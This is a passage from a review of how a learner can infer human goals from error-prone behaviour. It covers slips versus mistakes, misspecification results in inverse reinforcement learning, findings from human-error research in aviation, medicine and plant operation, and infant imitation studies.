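Slips and mistakes have different effects on inference as data accumulates. Suppose a commuter wants the quickest walk to work, which is route B, but slips onto the longer, prettier route A on 5% of mornings. The learner knows the slip rate and starts with even odds on two possible goals, speed and the view. Each morning on route B multiplies the odds of speed by 19, and each morning on route A divides them by 19. After 20 mornings with one slip, the odds are $19^{18}$ to 1 in favour of speed, the correct goal.

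Now suppose she still wants speed but wrongly believes that route A is quicker. She takes A on 19 mornings and slips onto B once. The same learner wrongly infers, at odds of $19^{18}$ to 1, that she walks for the view, and another month of similar mornings would increase those odds.

A two-level model prevents this runaway confidence. Let the learner allow a 1% chance that a commuter in a hurry holds the false belief. The belief then explains the mornings on route A as well as a love of the view does, and the odds settle at

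$$\frac{P(\text{view} \mid \text{mornings})}{P(\text{speed} \mid \text{mornings})} \approx \frac{P(\text{view})}{P(\text{speed}) \times 0.01}$$

If the learner starts with even odds, the result is 100 to 1 that she walks for the view. If it starts with odds based on only one commuter in a hundred doing so, the result is about 1 to 1. Observing her on route A on more mornings barely changes either figure. The learner assumed everything on the right-hand side before it observed her walk.

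Some slips also repeat. If Norman sets out for the fish store but drives home out of habit on most trips, averaging over the trips will not remove the error. The statistical effect of an error depends on whether it recurs in the same situation. Mistakes usually recur, while slips usually don't unless a strong habit causes them.

### Extra evidence and the assumptions it needs

The obvious solution is to assume something about how people plan, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do. Armstrong and Mindermann agree with this approach. They call such assumptions normative because they define what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which no observation can settle. They argue that people must share assumptions of this kind, since people constantly judge one another's goals and often agree.

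Another reply is to watch the person in several environments. This narrows down her goals if she plans perfectly, but it doesn't help by itself when her planning is unknown, because a new environment only adds situations for the policy to cover. Suppose the commuter switches to route B after someone shows her a map. We would naturally conclude that she had been mistaken, but a learner without assumptions could equally conclude that she likes route A before seeing a map and route B afterwards.

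The map is very informative, though, under a modest assumption. Suppose it corrects the false belief nine times out of ten and has no effect on a taste for views. The probability that she takes route B on a given morning is then 86% if she had been mistaken and 5% if she walks for the view. Seeing her take it once moves the odds from even to about 17 to 1 in favour of a mistake.

The learner could also ask her. But her answer is also behaviour that the learner has to interpret, and "I thought it was quicker" is evidence of a false belief only if the learner assumes that she is sincere and knows her own mind. That assumption is usually sensible, but it is weaker for questions about what she values or whether a choice was rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed people's answers, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was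 rational after hearing an argument.

Inferring a goal from a correction also requires an assumption. When someone presses the toaster switch, stops and then presses the kettle switch, an observer assumes that the second press was the intended one. That is nearly always right, but an observer who modelled the person as the perverse planner would conclude the opposite.

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by setting the goal themselves. If they ask people to make tea, the reward function is known and the behaviour reveals the errors. But a planner maps every possible goal to behaviour, and a known task shows the behaviour for only one. To use the result elsewhere, the learner must assume that people plan the same way when they make coffee. Experiments that learn biases from data depend on this kind of assumption.

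Finally, one might look inside the person's reasoning. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only one unlikely hand can beat. She calls his bet. She may want money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have taken his confident manner as a sign that he holds the unlikely hand. These opposite goals lead to the same action. A printout of her decision procedure would show which explanation is right if one of its variables were clearly an estimate based on the cards. With a human brain, someone would first have to work out what each variable stands for.

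### Which wrong error models are harmless

No assumption about human error will be exactly right, so it matters how much damage a wrong one does. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this for the most common models. Their setting has finitely many situations and actions, unlimited data, and a person whose action probabilities depend only on the current situation. They use two standards of success: the weaker requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

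| Model the learner assumes | Departures that leave the best behaviour right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None; the ranking is out of reach even if people are perfect |
| Boltzmann | Any in which the best actions are still the most likely and no action has zero probability | A wrong value of $\beta$ only |
| Maximum causal entropy (a step-by-step relative of the model of Ziebart and colleagues) | No simple condition known | A wrong weight on randomness only |

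The middle row shows that a Boltzmann learner can have a quite inaccurate model of how slips arise and still identify the best behaviour, as long as the right action remains the most common one in every situation. A person who slips at a constant rate of 5% meets this condition. The learner will still estimate incorrectly how bad the other options are, because it infers how bad an error is from how often the person makes it. This matters if the best option later becomes unavailable and a machine has to choose the second best.

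Mistakes usually violate the condition, because the most common action is then the wrong one. Skalse and Abate prove a separate result for two kinds of mistaken planning: false beliefs about what actions do, and a wrong discount rate. The discount rate is the factor by which a person values later rewards less than immediate ones, and a wrong rate covers some cases of short-sighted planning. If the learner's assumption about either differs at all from how the person really plans, the learner is no longer guaranteed to identify the best behaviour. The proof assumes that the behavioural model predicts the same behaviour after any change to the reward that cannot affect which policies are better, as all the models in the table do. For the discount rate, it also assumes that actions have some effect on what happens next.

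In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that it might not. They measured the distance between reward functions from 0, when both rank policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, however small, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. The same holds for errors in beliefs about what actions do.

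The problem comes from rewards and penalties that cancel out at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose a learner adds a reward of 990 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.99, the penalty is discounted to 990, so the two cancel out and behaviour does not change. At 0.98, the penalty is discounted to only 980, so entering the room brings a net gain of 10. Larger rewards and penalties can make this gain arbitrarily large. Few people have goals of this form, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the set of possible rewards may avoid the problem. Their 2022 paper gives the example of a reward for a single event, where the discount rate no longer affects which behaviour is best. Wanting a cup of tea is roughly such a goal.

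The 2024 paper also proves that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, is safe against arbitrarily small changes in behaviour. The theorem assumes that the candidate rewards include every reward function of some fixed overall size, and it uses the same distance scale. One reason for the result is that people can be nearly indifferent between options. Someone who chooses tea 50.1% of the time and someone who chooses it 49.9% of the time behave almost identically, but their preferences are opposite, which is the largest possible error on that scale. Neither cares much which drink she gets, so the practical loss is small. The theorem therefore limits what can be guaranteed but does not show that harm is likely.

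### When small modelling errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions, though it begins with a negative theorem. For any task with continuous actions, any set of demonstrations and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one, with a squared error of more than half the largest possible value. But the theorem relies on a contrived person, who follows the model everywhere except in tiny regions around the actions in the data, which she takes far more often than the model predicts.

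Their positive theorem excludes such people. It assumes that a single reward best explains the data under the true model, and that both the true and the assumed action probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further cannot make the action attractive again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

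Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred reward, $\theta^*$ is the true one, and $c$ measures how strongly the log-concavity holds. $D$ is the average divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones, over the situations she visits. Reducing the error in the model therefore lowers the upper bound on the error in the reward. The actual error may still rise at some step, as long as it stays within the bound.

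Hong and colleagues also bound $D$ for false beliefs and for short-sightedness, in proportion to the size of each. The factor for false beliefs is 75,000 in one of their test settings, a grid with five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98. If the person thinks her moves go astray 29% of the time when the true rate is 30%, the upper bound on the squared error is about 3,000 divided by $c$. The squared error in that test cannot exceed 9 anyway, because the reward parameter lies between 1 and 4.

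Hong and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the bounds. When they simulated false beliefs and short-sightedness, small errors in the model produced small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The players' mistakes were systematic, as they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed near-perfect play misjudged where the pad was, but its estimate improved steadily as the researchers blended more of the players' real behaviour into the assumed model.

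This is direct evidence that modelling a real mistake can improve goal inference. The case was favourable, though, because the learner had to infer only one number, the pad's position, and the better model came from players whose target the researchers knew.

Skalse and Abate object that more than one reward usually fits the data equally well, that nobody has shown when log-concavity holds, and that two rewards can be numerically close yet rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues concede part of this, giving a small navigation task where log-concavity fails because going up is best when the reward is low or high but not in between. Much of the disagreement is about how many goals the learner has to consider. Tiny modelling errors can ruin the inference if a goal can be any assignment of numbers to events, but they seem tolerable if the goal is the position of a landing pad.

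### Imperfect demonstrators and people who are still learning

Two papers from 2026 replace a detailed error model with a weaker assumption. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses through errors of any kind. The learner keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator's loss stays within their own limit.

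The guarantees require limits generous enough not to exclude the true reward. If they are, the surviving set of rewards is accurate when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to the best behaviour and their limits are small. It can also be accurate when nobody comes close, provided each seriously wrong reward is excluded by at least one demonstrator's limit. This second guarantee also needs tight limits, so someone must know fairly precisely how badly each person performs.

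Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and otherwise took the best route without any, so the errors were mistakes caused by missing knowledge. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of perfect under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. For a maximum-entropy learner that pooled the same data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The method used the same rough limit for every demonstrator, so it did not need precise limits in this test.

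The learner never had to separate slips from mistakes, but it relied on different people making different mistakes. If every demonstrator fills the same broken kettle, they all have zero loss under a reward for filling broken kettles, so no limit on loss can exclude that reward.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider mistakes that fade as a person finds out what works. First they assume only that her average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The learner can then find her best action by copying whatever she did last, and its total loss is at most one unit more than the limit on hers. But it cannot recover how much she values the alternatives. If she settles on tea, for example, the learner can infer that she likes tea best, but not whether coffee is a close second.

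In the other case, she keeps making Boltzmann errors while her estimates of the rewards converge on the truth. The learner can then recover the values, because she makes an error less often the more reward it loses her. If she ends up choosing tea 73% of the time and coffee 27%, and $\beta$ is 1, tea is worth about one unit more to her. To recover the values, the learner must know $\beta$ and the sum of the rewards. The method would give wrong values for someone who slips at a constant rate however much reward is lost. Both cases assume that the person eventually learns which option is better, but a commuter who never tries route B may never discover that it is quicker.

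### What a two-level error model has to assume

A two-level model's probabilities of mistaken plans must come from a source other than the behaviour it is meant to explain. If both goals and mistakes are fitted to the same demonstrations, with no other constraint on either, then different combinations of the two can explain the behaviour equally well, as with Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs, and a better fit would not show that the model has separated them correctly.

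The model also needs the assumption that people's plans serve their goals more often than they defeat them, which excludes the perverse planner. For slips, it is often enough that the intended action remains the most likely one in each situation. For mistakes, the learner also needs a situation in which a mistaken person and a person with an unusual goal would act differently, such as when the person sees a map, when a plan fails, or when another demonstrator has different beliefs. It then needs a correct prediction of how each would act.

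A short list of plausible goals makes it easier to tell errors from goals, but the list may omit the person's real goal. If speed is the only goal on the list, the learner will classify every morning on the scenic route as an error, and a machine built on it will keep steering a contented walker onto the main road. Including the view as a goal reduces this risk but does not remove it. Suppose that one commuter in a hundred walks for the view, and that the learner assumes 10% of hurried commuters hold the false belief, when only 1% do. It will then put the odds that a commuter on route A is mistaken at about 10 to 1, when the correct odds are even. Observing more mornings on route A, however many, will not correct this estimate.

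## What studies of human error found at work and in the laboratory

A two-level error model requires estimates of how likely slips and mistaken plans are, and the demonstrations alone can't provide them. Research on human error is an obvious source. Psychologists and safety analysts have collected errors from kitchens, cockpits, hospital wards and simulated control rooms, and often asked the people involved what they had been trying to do. Their findings help a learner only if slips and mistaken plans differ in observable ways, such as where they happen, what form they take or how soon people correct them.

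### How slips happen

In Norman's theory, stored routines handle each turn on a familiar drive home, so the driver doesn't have to plan the turns and can attend to other things. But several routines are active at any moment, and the wrong one can take over.

Norman calls the drive past the fish store a capture error, in which a strong habit replaces an intended action that begins in much the same way. In another of his examples, someone who had recently played cards was counting pages at a copying machine and went from ten to "Jack, Queen, King." In a description error, the intention doesn't specify the object closely enough, so the person does the right thing to the wrong object. One person put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size. Another wanted to measure out rice but poured cooking oil into the measuring cup, because both were in glass containers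 on the counter.

People can also forget an intention while still carrying out the routine it started. One of Norman's informants walked to the bedroom, could not remember why, went back to the dining room, noticed a pair of dirty glasses and returned to the bedroom for a handkerchief. An observer would have seen two trips to the bedroom, one of them apparently pointless. Forgetting an intention can make people skip a step, repeat one or mix up two. One student at a salad bar had croutons in one hand and a five-dollar bill in the other, and tasted the bill when they meant to eat the croutons.

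Reason estimates, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, that about 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions of a strong habit. The person carries out a complete, orderly sequence that belongs to another activity, usually one she has performed often and recently, in a similar place and with similar objects. These slips are most likely during routine tasks in familiar surroundings, when she is preoccupied and something has changed. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker and hit a low railway bridge, killing six people. He told the inquest that he had not had it in mind that he was driving a double-decker.

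Interruptions have a different effect. Someone who returns to a task may misjudge how far she had got, and so skip or repeat a step. Alexander (1998), in *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain*, found a related pattern in 245 incidents that airline crews had reported to a confidential US safety database. Interruptions, for instance by a flight attendant, contributed to 20 lapses and no slips, whereas equipment trouble contributed to 13 lapses and 9 slips. Some form of inattention contributed to 89% of lapses and 80% of slips, but only 39% of mistakes.

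Errors are also more common in some places than in others. Reason reports that a small number of signals accounted for a very large proportion of the times British train drivers passed a red signal in one period, probably because those signals were badly placed or hard to see. *Perspectives on Human Error* describes research on pilots who misread instruments or operated the wrong control, especially when they were busy. The researchers linked these errors to the design of the displays and the layout of the controls.

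The constant-error model is therefore wrong about slips as well as mistakes. Suppose a driver reaches a junction with four exits, one leading to the fish store and another leading home, and she slips 5% of the time. If she wants fish and every wrong exit is equally likely, she takes the road home with probability 1.7%. For a learner that starts with even odds on the two destinations, observing her take that road raises the odds that she wants to go home to 57 to 1. Suppose instead that 40% of her slips are habit intrusions that all lead home, and the rest are spread evenly over the three wrong exits. The probability that she takes the road home when she wants fish rises to 3%, and the learner's odds fall to about 32 to 1.

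They should probably fall further, because Reason's 40% is an average over all kinds of slips, and this junction is the kind of place where habits intrude. The Boltzmann model doesn't solve the problem either, because it has no term for how often the person has taken an action before.

### Skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based errors

Reason relates slips and mistakes to three levels of performance, which he took from the control engineer Jens Rasmussen. At the skill-based level, people carry out practised routines with little conscious attention, and their errors are slips and lapses. At the rule-based level, they recognise a type of situation and apply a solution they have learned. At the knowledge-based level, no solution they have learned fits, so they have to work one out. Errors at the last two levels are mistakes.

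Reason gives three medical examples of errors that put the wrong dose on a prescription. A physician who writes 5 mg instead of 0.5 mg has slipped. One who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney disease has made a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who doesn't adjust the dose, because he or she doesn't know that such patients need it adjusted, has made a knowledge-based mistake.

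Rule-based mistakes can be very regular. A technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster in London had a habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. A learner watching him on many jobs would probably have seen the same wrong action on most of them. Other rule-based mistakes come from good rules. A doctor who assumes, during a flu epidemic, that a feverish child has flu will usually be right, but may miss a case of meningitis. A learner that had seen only the flu cases would have no evidence that the doctor's rule could fail. The University of New Mexico's list of Reason's categories includes "first exceptions" among the ways people misapply good rules.

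Knowledge-based mistakes are less repetitive than rule-based ones. People learn by trial and error in a new situation, so they may get something wrong on one attempt and then get it right, or get it wrong in another way, on the next. The argument that slips average out over many demonstrations while mistakes accumulate therefore applies best to rule-based mistakes. Some of the mistakes novices make may average out too.

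Reason thinks one tendency shapes nearly all these errors. When attention, memory or knowledge is missing, people fall back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. The bus driver and the doctor in the flu epidemic both did this. An oddly familiar action may therefore be a sign of error, but an observer can't tell from it whether the error was a slip or a mistake.

The levels also affect one another, but the simplest two-level model gives a person the same slip rate whatever plan she is following. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) reports that people make more slips as a task becomes more complex, while the number of mistakes doesn't change. One explanation, from Rizzo and colleagues, is that someone who has to think hard about a plan has less attention left for carrying it out. Understanding the plan seems to reduce slips.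 In an experiment described in *Behind Human Error*, people assembling an electrical circuit made more execution errors when their instructions only listed the steps than when the instructions explained how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function. A learner should probably expect more slips from people whose plan is new to them, even if the plan is sound.

### How often each kind occurs

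The proportions of slips, lapses and mistakes vary widely between sets of records. The table shows three sets, all as Alexander reports them. Allwood had 16 people think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. Alexander's own figures come from the airline incidents. Wiegmann and Shappell classified errors in US Navy and Marine Corps aviation accidents.

| Errors recorded | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
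|---|---|---|---|
| Allwood, statistics problems | 62% | 9% | 26% |
| Alexander, 244 classified airline incidents | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| Wiegmann and Shappell, military aviation accidents | not separated | not separated | 57% |

In the table, errors of execution in Allwood's study count as slips, skipped steps as lapses, and wrong methods and higher-level mathematical errors as mistakes. In a study of marine engineers, 36 officers made 86 errors while dealing with faults in a simulated supertanker control room. They carried out a procedure incompletely in 27% of cases and wrongly identified the fault in 26%.

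Wiegmann and Shappell's result also depends on the scheme they used. Under Reason's categories, mistakes were the largest group in both major accidents (58%) and minor ones (55%). When they sorted the errors by stage of information processing, the largest group was errors in executing a response, at 45.5%. So the same accident records can point to either poor planning or poor execution as the pilots' most common failure. Shappell and Wiegmann later built Reason's ideas into the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which covers supervision and organisational influences as well as operators' errors.

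Hospital figures are harder to divide into slips and mistakes. In a study by Barker (1962), summarised by Alexander, an observer watched nine nurses give medication and recorded 93 errors. Of these, 37% were missed doses, 21% were doses that were too large or too small, and 18% were drugs that nobody had ordered for that patient. The rest were extra doses, doses at the wrong time and drugs in the wrong form. These categories describe what the nurse did, so a dose that is too large could be either a slip or a mistake. Barker estimated that about 51,000 errors occurred a year, but staff had filed only 36 reports.

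These percentages are shares of recorded errors, not error rates. A learner needs the error rate per opportunity, which can't be calculated from incident files because they don't count the times pilots entered the right altitude. Analysts who assess the safety of nuclear plants need such rates too. In SPAR-H, a method the US nuclear regulator uses, they start from a 1% chance of error in each diagnosis and a 0.1% chance in each action, then adjust these for stress, training and other conditions. The starting values are analysts' nominal figures, not rates measured by counting errors in demonstrations.

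SPAR-H's values still show how much depends on the rates. Under these values, a person who performs more than ten actions for each diagnosis will make more errors of action than of diagnosis, even though each diagnosis is ten times as likely to go wrong as each action. The values would also reverse one of the conclusions about the person walking between the café and the bank. With a slip rate of 5% per step and a 1% chance of a mistaken plan, a single wrong step was about 5 times as likely to come from a slip as from a mistaken plan. If the slip rate were 0.1%, the same step would be about 10 times as likely to come from a mistaken plan. Slip rates may well differ that much between a trained plant operator and someone walking down a street, so a learner needs to check rates from one setting before using them in another.

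### Who notices an error, and how soon

People can catch a slip in the act, but they usually discover a mistake only from its outcome. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, adds that mistakes "can pass unnoticed for long periods" and may still be debated even after someone detects them. Bove (2002), who studied air traffic management, found many schemes for classifying the causes of error but very little knowledge of how people detect and recover from errors.

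Allwood's students noticed 87% of their slips (errors of execution) and 52% of their mistakes (errors in choosing a method), which may explain part of the contrast between the laboratory and the accident files. Of every 100 errors, about 62 were slips and 21 were mistakes. The students missed about 8 of the slips and 10 of the mistakes, so mistakes slightly outnumbered slips among the errors they missed. Accident files record errors that nobody corrected in time, so they would contain a disproportionate share of mistakes even if most of the pilots' errors were slips. A full recording of a demonstration also includes the errors that the demonstrator caught, so it should contain a larger share of slips than an accident file.

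Some slips end too early for most recordings to capture. In laboratory tasks where people must respond quickly to a signal, the muscles for the wrong response sometimes tense slightly before the person makes the right one. Blavier and colleagues report that this happened ten times as often as actual errors.

Rizzo and colleagues compared slips and mistakes in more detail. They asked 16 people to think aloud while using a database, in two conditions with four sessions each. In one condition, the tasks varied in complexity. In the other, people searched for a different item each time, but always in the same record. The participants made 1,277 errors and noticed 1,097 (86%). The table gives the percentages for the varied tasks first, then the repeated search.

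| How people noticed the error | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden recognition | 72%, 82% | 42%, 82% | 15%, 29% |
| Suspicion about something odd | 4%, 4% | 35%, 10% | 57%, 37% |
| Routine check | 7%, 5% | 9%, 3% | 10%, 2% |
| Not at all | 16%, 5% | 14%, 6% | 18%, 32% |

In the varied tasks, people eventually noticed nearly all kinds of error equally often, but in different ways. They usually recognised a slip outright, whereas with a knowledge-based mistake they more often saw that something was odd and then had to find out what had gone wrong. In the repeated search, they also missed far more knowledge-based mistakes than slips.

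A sudden correction is therefore evidence of a slip, though its strength varies with the task and the type of mistake. In the varied tasks, sudden recognition was 4.8 times as likely after a slip as after a knowledge-based mistake, but only 1.7 times as likely as after a rule-based one. In the repeated search, it was 2.8 times as likely after a slip as after a knowledge-based mistake, but about equally likely after a slip and a rule-based mistake, so it would not have helped an observer tell those two apart. A missing correction can also help distinguish errors, because Allwood's students were 3.7 times as likely to miss an error of method as an error of execution.

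These cues would be weaker for a learner than the figures suggest, because the researchers could hear people thinking aloud. Sudden recognition also did not always follow immediately after the error. People can also notice a slip without undoing it, as when the smoker couldn't get his money back from the coffee machine.

People can be late to correct everyday errors. Sellen's *Detection of Everyday Errors* used diaries that recorded nearly 600 errors. According to Alexander, 75 people kept the diaries. The diarists noticed about 11% of the errors from the action itself and 40% from its outcome. In another 8%, something physically stopped them, as when a key doesn't fit a lock, and in 16% another person stepped in. The remaining 26% were lapses, which people noticed when something reminded them of what they had meant to do. One of Norman's informants poured orange juice into a coffee mug,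 drank it and discovered the slip only when she wanted coffee. People can't record errors they never notice, so the true share of late or missing corrections must be higher.

Lapses don't fit the rule that people quickly correct errors of execution. Norman points out that when someone forgets both an action and the intention behind it, both she and an onlooker have little evidence of the error. The nurses in Barker's study noticed none of their 93 errors, the most common of which were missed doses. A learner that identifies slips by whether people quickly correct them would therefore mistake many forgotten steps for deliberate omissions.

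In the incident reports, the pilots who made the errors noticed 14% of slips, 26% of lapses and 19% of mistakes themselves, and the differences were too small to rule out chance. Alexander had expected pilots to notice a larger share of their slips than of their mistakes. But pilots had little reason to report a slip they had corrected within seconds, so the database is a poor source of evidence on quick corrections. Missing reports less easily explain why pilots themselves noticed 12 of 24 knowledge-based errors but only 19% of skill-based ones. Perhaps people watch the results of their actions more closely when they know a situation is unfamiliar.

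The learner watches someone else act, so evidence on how well observers detect errors is more relevant to it than evidence on how well people detect their own. In Woods's 1984 study of nuclear plant operators, which Blavier and colleagues summarise, operators easily detected their own slips but needed someone new to the situation to detect a wrong diagnosis. In a 1997 study by Doireau and colleagues, people who watched someone else perform a task spotted mistakes more easily than slips, and experts did better than others. These results look encouraging for a machine that watches people.

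However, the onlookers in such studies usually know what the person is supposed to achieve. Air traffic controllers noticed about half of the errors in Alexander's reports because they had told the pilots where to fly. A pilot who misunderstands an instruction sees no conflict between what he is doing and what he believes he should do, but the controller can compare the aircraft's position with the instruction. A learner that is still inferring the goal can't make that comparison.

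### How reliable the categories are

Alexander had two researchers code each of the pilots' reports independently and then discuss any disagreement until they settled on an answer, so the final figures don't show how often they disagreed at first. The researchers also classified each error as skill-based, rule-based or knowledge-based, which allows another check on the coding. On Reason's account, slips and lapses are skill-based and mistakes belong to the other two levels. The 49 slips and 101 lapses should therefore have given 150 skill-based errors, but the researchers counted 185.

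At least 35 of the 94 mistakes (14% of all the errors) must therefore also have been labelled "skill-based", which Reason's scheme doesn't allow. This happened even though the researchers had a written account of every incident and had talked through their disagreements. Wiegmann and Shappell placed 91% of the errors in their accident files in one of Reason's categories, but this is weaker evidence for the categories than it seems, because another analyst might have chosen different ones.

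Errors are hard to classify partly because one error can have several causes. Norman describes people who turn the starter of a car when the engine is already running. They may have repeated a step, or they may have misjudged the state of the car, which would make it a mode error. Norman counts both as slips. Bolton (2017), in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, calls the boundaries between Reason's types of slip fuzzy because Reason defined them informally. A learner must distinguish intended actions from unintended ones, but it can ignore many of the boundaries between types of slip. For example, it doesn't have to determine whether habit or a similar-looking object caused a slip, provided it assigns the wrong action about the right probability.

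To tell slips from mistakes, analysts rely on what people tell them. In one of Alexander's examples, a controller cleared an aircraft to descend to 8,000 feet and the captain entered 3,000. The researchers classed this as a slip because the captain had understood the instruction and meant to enter 8,000. If he had misheard it as 3,000, the same hand movements would have been a mistake. The researchers knew the assigned altitude and had the captain's account of what he understood and intended, but a learner watching the cockpit would have only the number he entered and whatever happened next. Even written accounts often lack the necessary detail. Alexander's analysis included only 245 of the 1,091 reports that met the other criteria, and it excluded many of the rest because they didn't explain how the error was discovered.

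Analysts also usually know the outcome, which can make a reasonable compromise look like an error. *Behind Human Error* gives the example of an anaesthetist who finds a faint hint that a patient might have a problem. She could order more tests, but they would probably find nothing, and would delay the operation, cost money and annoy the surgeons. If she goes ahead and the patient comes to harm, an investigator may conclude that she made an error. If the patient is fine, probably nobody will mention her decision. Her behaviour is the same in both cases and, like that of the worker who leaves his harness on the ground, shows how she weighs safety against her other goals.

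Written procedures can also make sensible behaviour look like an error. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the managers of another plant ordered their staff to follow every procedure exactly. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so the workers quietly departed from them. One described this as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". A learner that took the procedures to be the workers' plan would count these departures as errors, even when they best served the managers' goal.

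Some researchers object more generally to the study of individual error. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* concludes that such study has been useful, but that the field must now look beyond individuals to failures of whole systems. They argue that blaming an accident on an operator's error draws attention away from whatever made the error likely, such as a confusing display or an excessive workload. This is a good reason for accident investigations not to stop at "human error". It is a weaker objection to using the error categories for goal inference, which aims to find out what one person wanted, not to assign blame.

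The critics' evidence is still useful for building error models. If the layout of a panel makes pilots reach for the wrong lever, the model should make that slip more probable on that panel, instead of giving each pilot a fixed error rate. The same applies to interruptions and workload. A learner that can observe the surroundings has some of the information needed to estimate when slips are likely, even though it can't observe the person's intention.

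### From visible deviations to their causes

Another way to classify errors is by what an observer can see. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, calls the visible form of an error its phenotype and the cause its genotype. His simplest phenotypes include leaving out an action, repeating it, performing it too early and inserting an action that isn't in the plan. These combine into larger patterns, such as a reversal, where two neighbouring actions happen in the wrong order, and a capture, where a series of inserted actions belongs to another task.

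One phenotype can have several causes, and one cause can produce several phenotypes. In Alexander's reports, of 88 cases in which an aircraft left its assigned altitude, 19% began with a slip, 48% with a lapse and 33% with a mistake. Of 79 cases in which an aircraft left its assigned course, the figures were 29%, 33% and 38%. An observer who knew only that the aircraft was off course would have learned almost nothing about whether the pilot had slipped or had the wrong plan. The observer might learn more from the sequence of actions that led there.

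Bolton tries to connect Hollnagel's visible forms with Reason's causes through a task model, a formal description of how to do a task correctly. The model breaks the task into activities and then into single actions. It specifies when each activity may start, repeat or end, and which actions can happen in any order. In a model of making tea, the teabag and the sugar could go into the cup in either order, but the kettle would need water before anyone switched it on. Without such a model, an observer might take an unusual but harmless order for an error.

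Bolton then classifies an error by where the person departs from the task model and what information she failed to attend to. Someone who switches on an empty kettle has overlooked a condition for starting, while someone who keeps adding sugar after she has put in enough has overlooked the condition for stopping. This gives a reason for each error, which calling them an early action and a repetition does not. Earlier methods could generate Hollnagel's simple forms by altering single actions in a task model, but they didn't give reasons either. Because the conditions are defined exactly, two analysts who use the same model and record should also be less likely to disagree.

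The approach assumes that the person has been trained to do the task properly, so it deals mainly with slips. It can't represent someone who has learned the wrong way to make tea and follows it perfectly. It also requires an analyst to supply the correct task, which a learner inferring goals doesn't know. The learner could handle slips by trying a separate task model for each goal it considers likely and counting the oversights the person would need to have made under each one. To handle mistakes, it would also need models of the wrong plans that people commonly follow for each goal, which a list of the conditions that a trained person might overlook doesn't contain.

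## How people infer goals from flawed actions

People regularly work out what someone wants from actions that go wrong, without a formal task model or a list of common wrong plans. If they do this by separating slips from mistaken plans, a machine might benefit from doing the same. Psychologists have studied how people infer these goals by letting infants copy failed actions and by asking adults to judge the goals of characters who make errors.

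### Infants and failed attempts

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried to do something with a toy and failed. His laboratory built five toys for the study, so the children could not have seen them before. They included a dumbbell that came apart with a hard pull and a box with a sunken button that the adult could press with a stick. Ten children watched the adult succeed three times with each toy. Another ten watched him fail three times with each toy, in a different way each time. For instance, he brought the stick down to the left of the button, then to the right, then too high. His words and face gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. Ten more children saw him handle the toys without attempting the acts, and ten saw no demonstration.

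The children who had seen only failures performed 4.0 of the five acts on average, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen the acts completed and 1.0 and 1.2 for the two control groups. The children could have copied the adult's actual movements instead, since nine of the ten who saw him merely handle the toys copied at least one of his arbitrary movements.

All the failures Meltzoff staged were slips, because the adult chose the right act but missed. The misses scattered around the target, as slips tend to. Someone who wrongly believed that the button was further to the left would have missed to the left every time, and Meltzoff did not test how infants would interpret such consistent misses. His result is evidence that infants can infer a goal despite slips, but not that they can tell slips from mistakes.

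In a second experiment, 60 children watched either a person's hands or a pair of mechanical pincers pull at the dumbbell and slip off. Afterwards, 60% of those who watched the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the pincers. Meltzoff concluded that infants understand the behaviour of people, but not of machines, in terms of goals. He left open whether they also think of an intention as a state of mind. No child saw the pincers succeed, so another possible explanation is that infants are less inclined to copy a machine.

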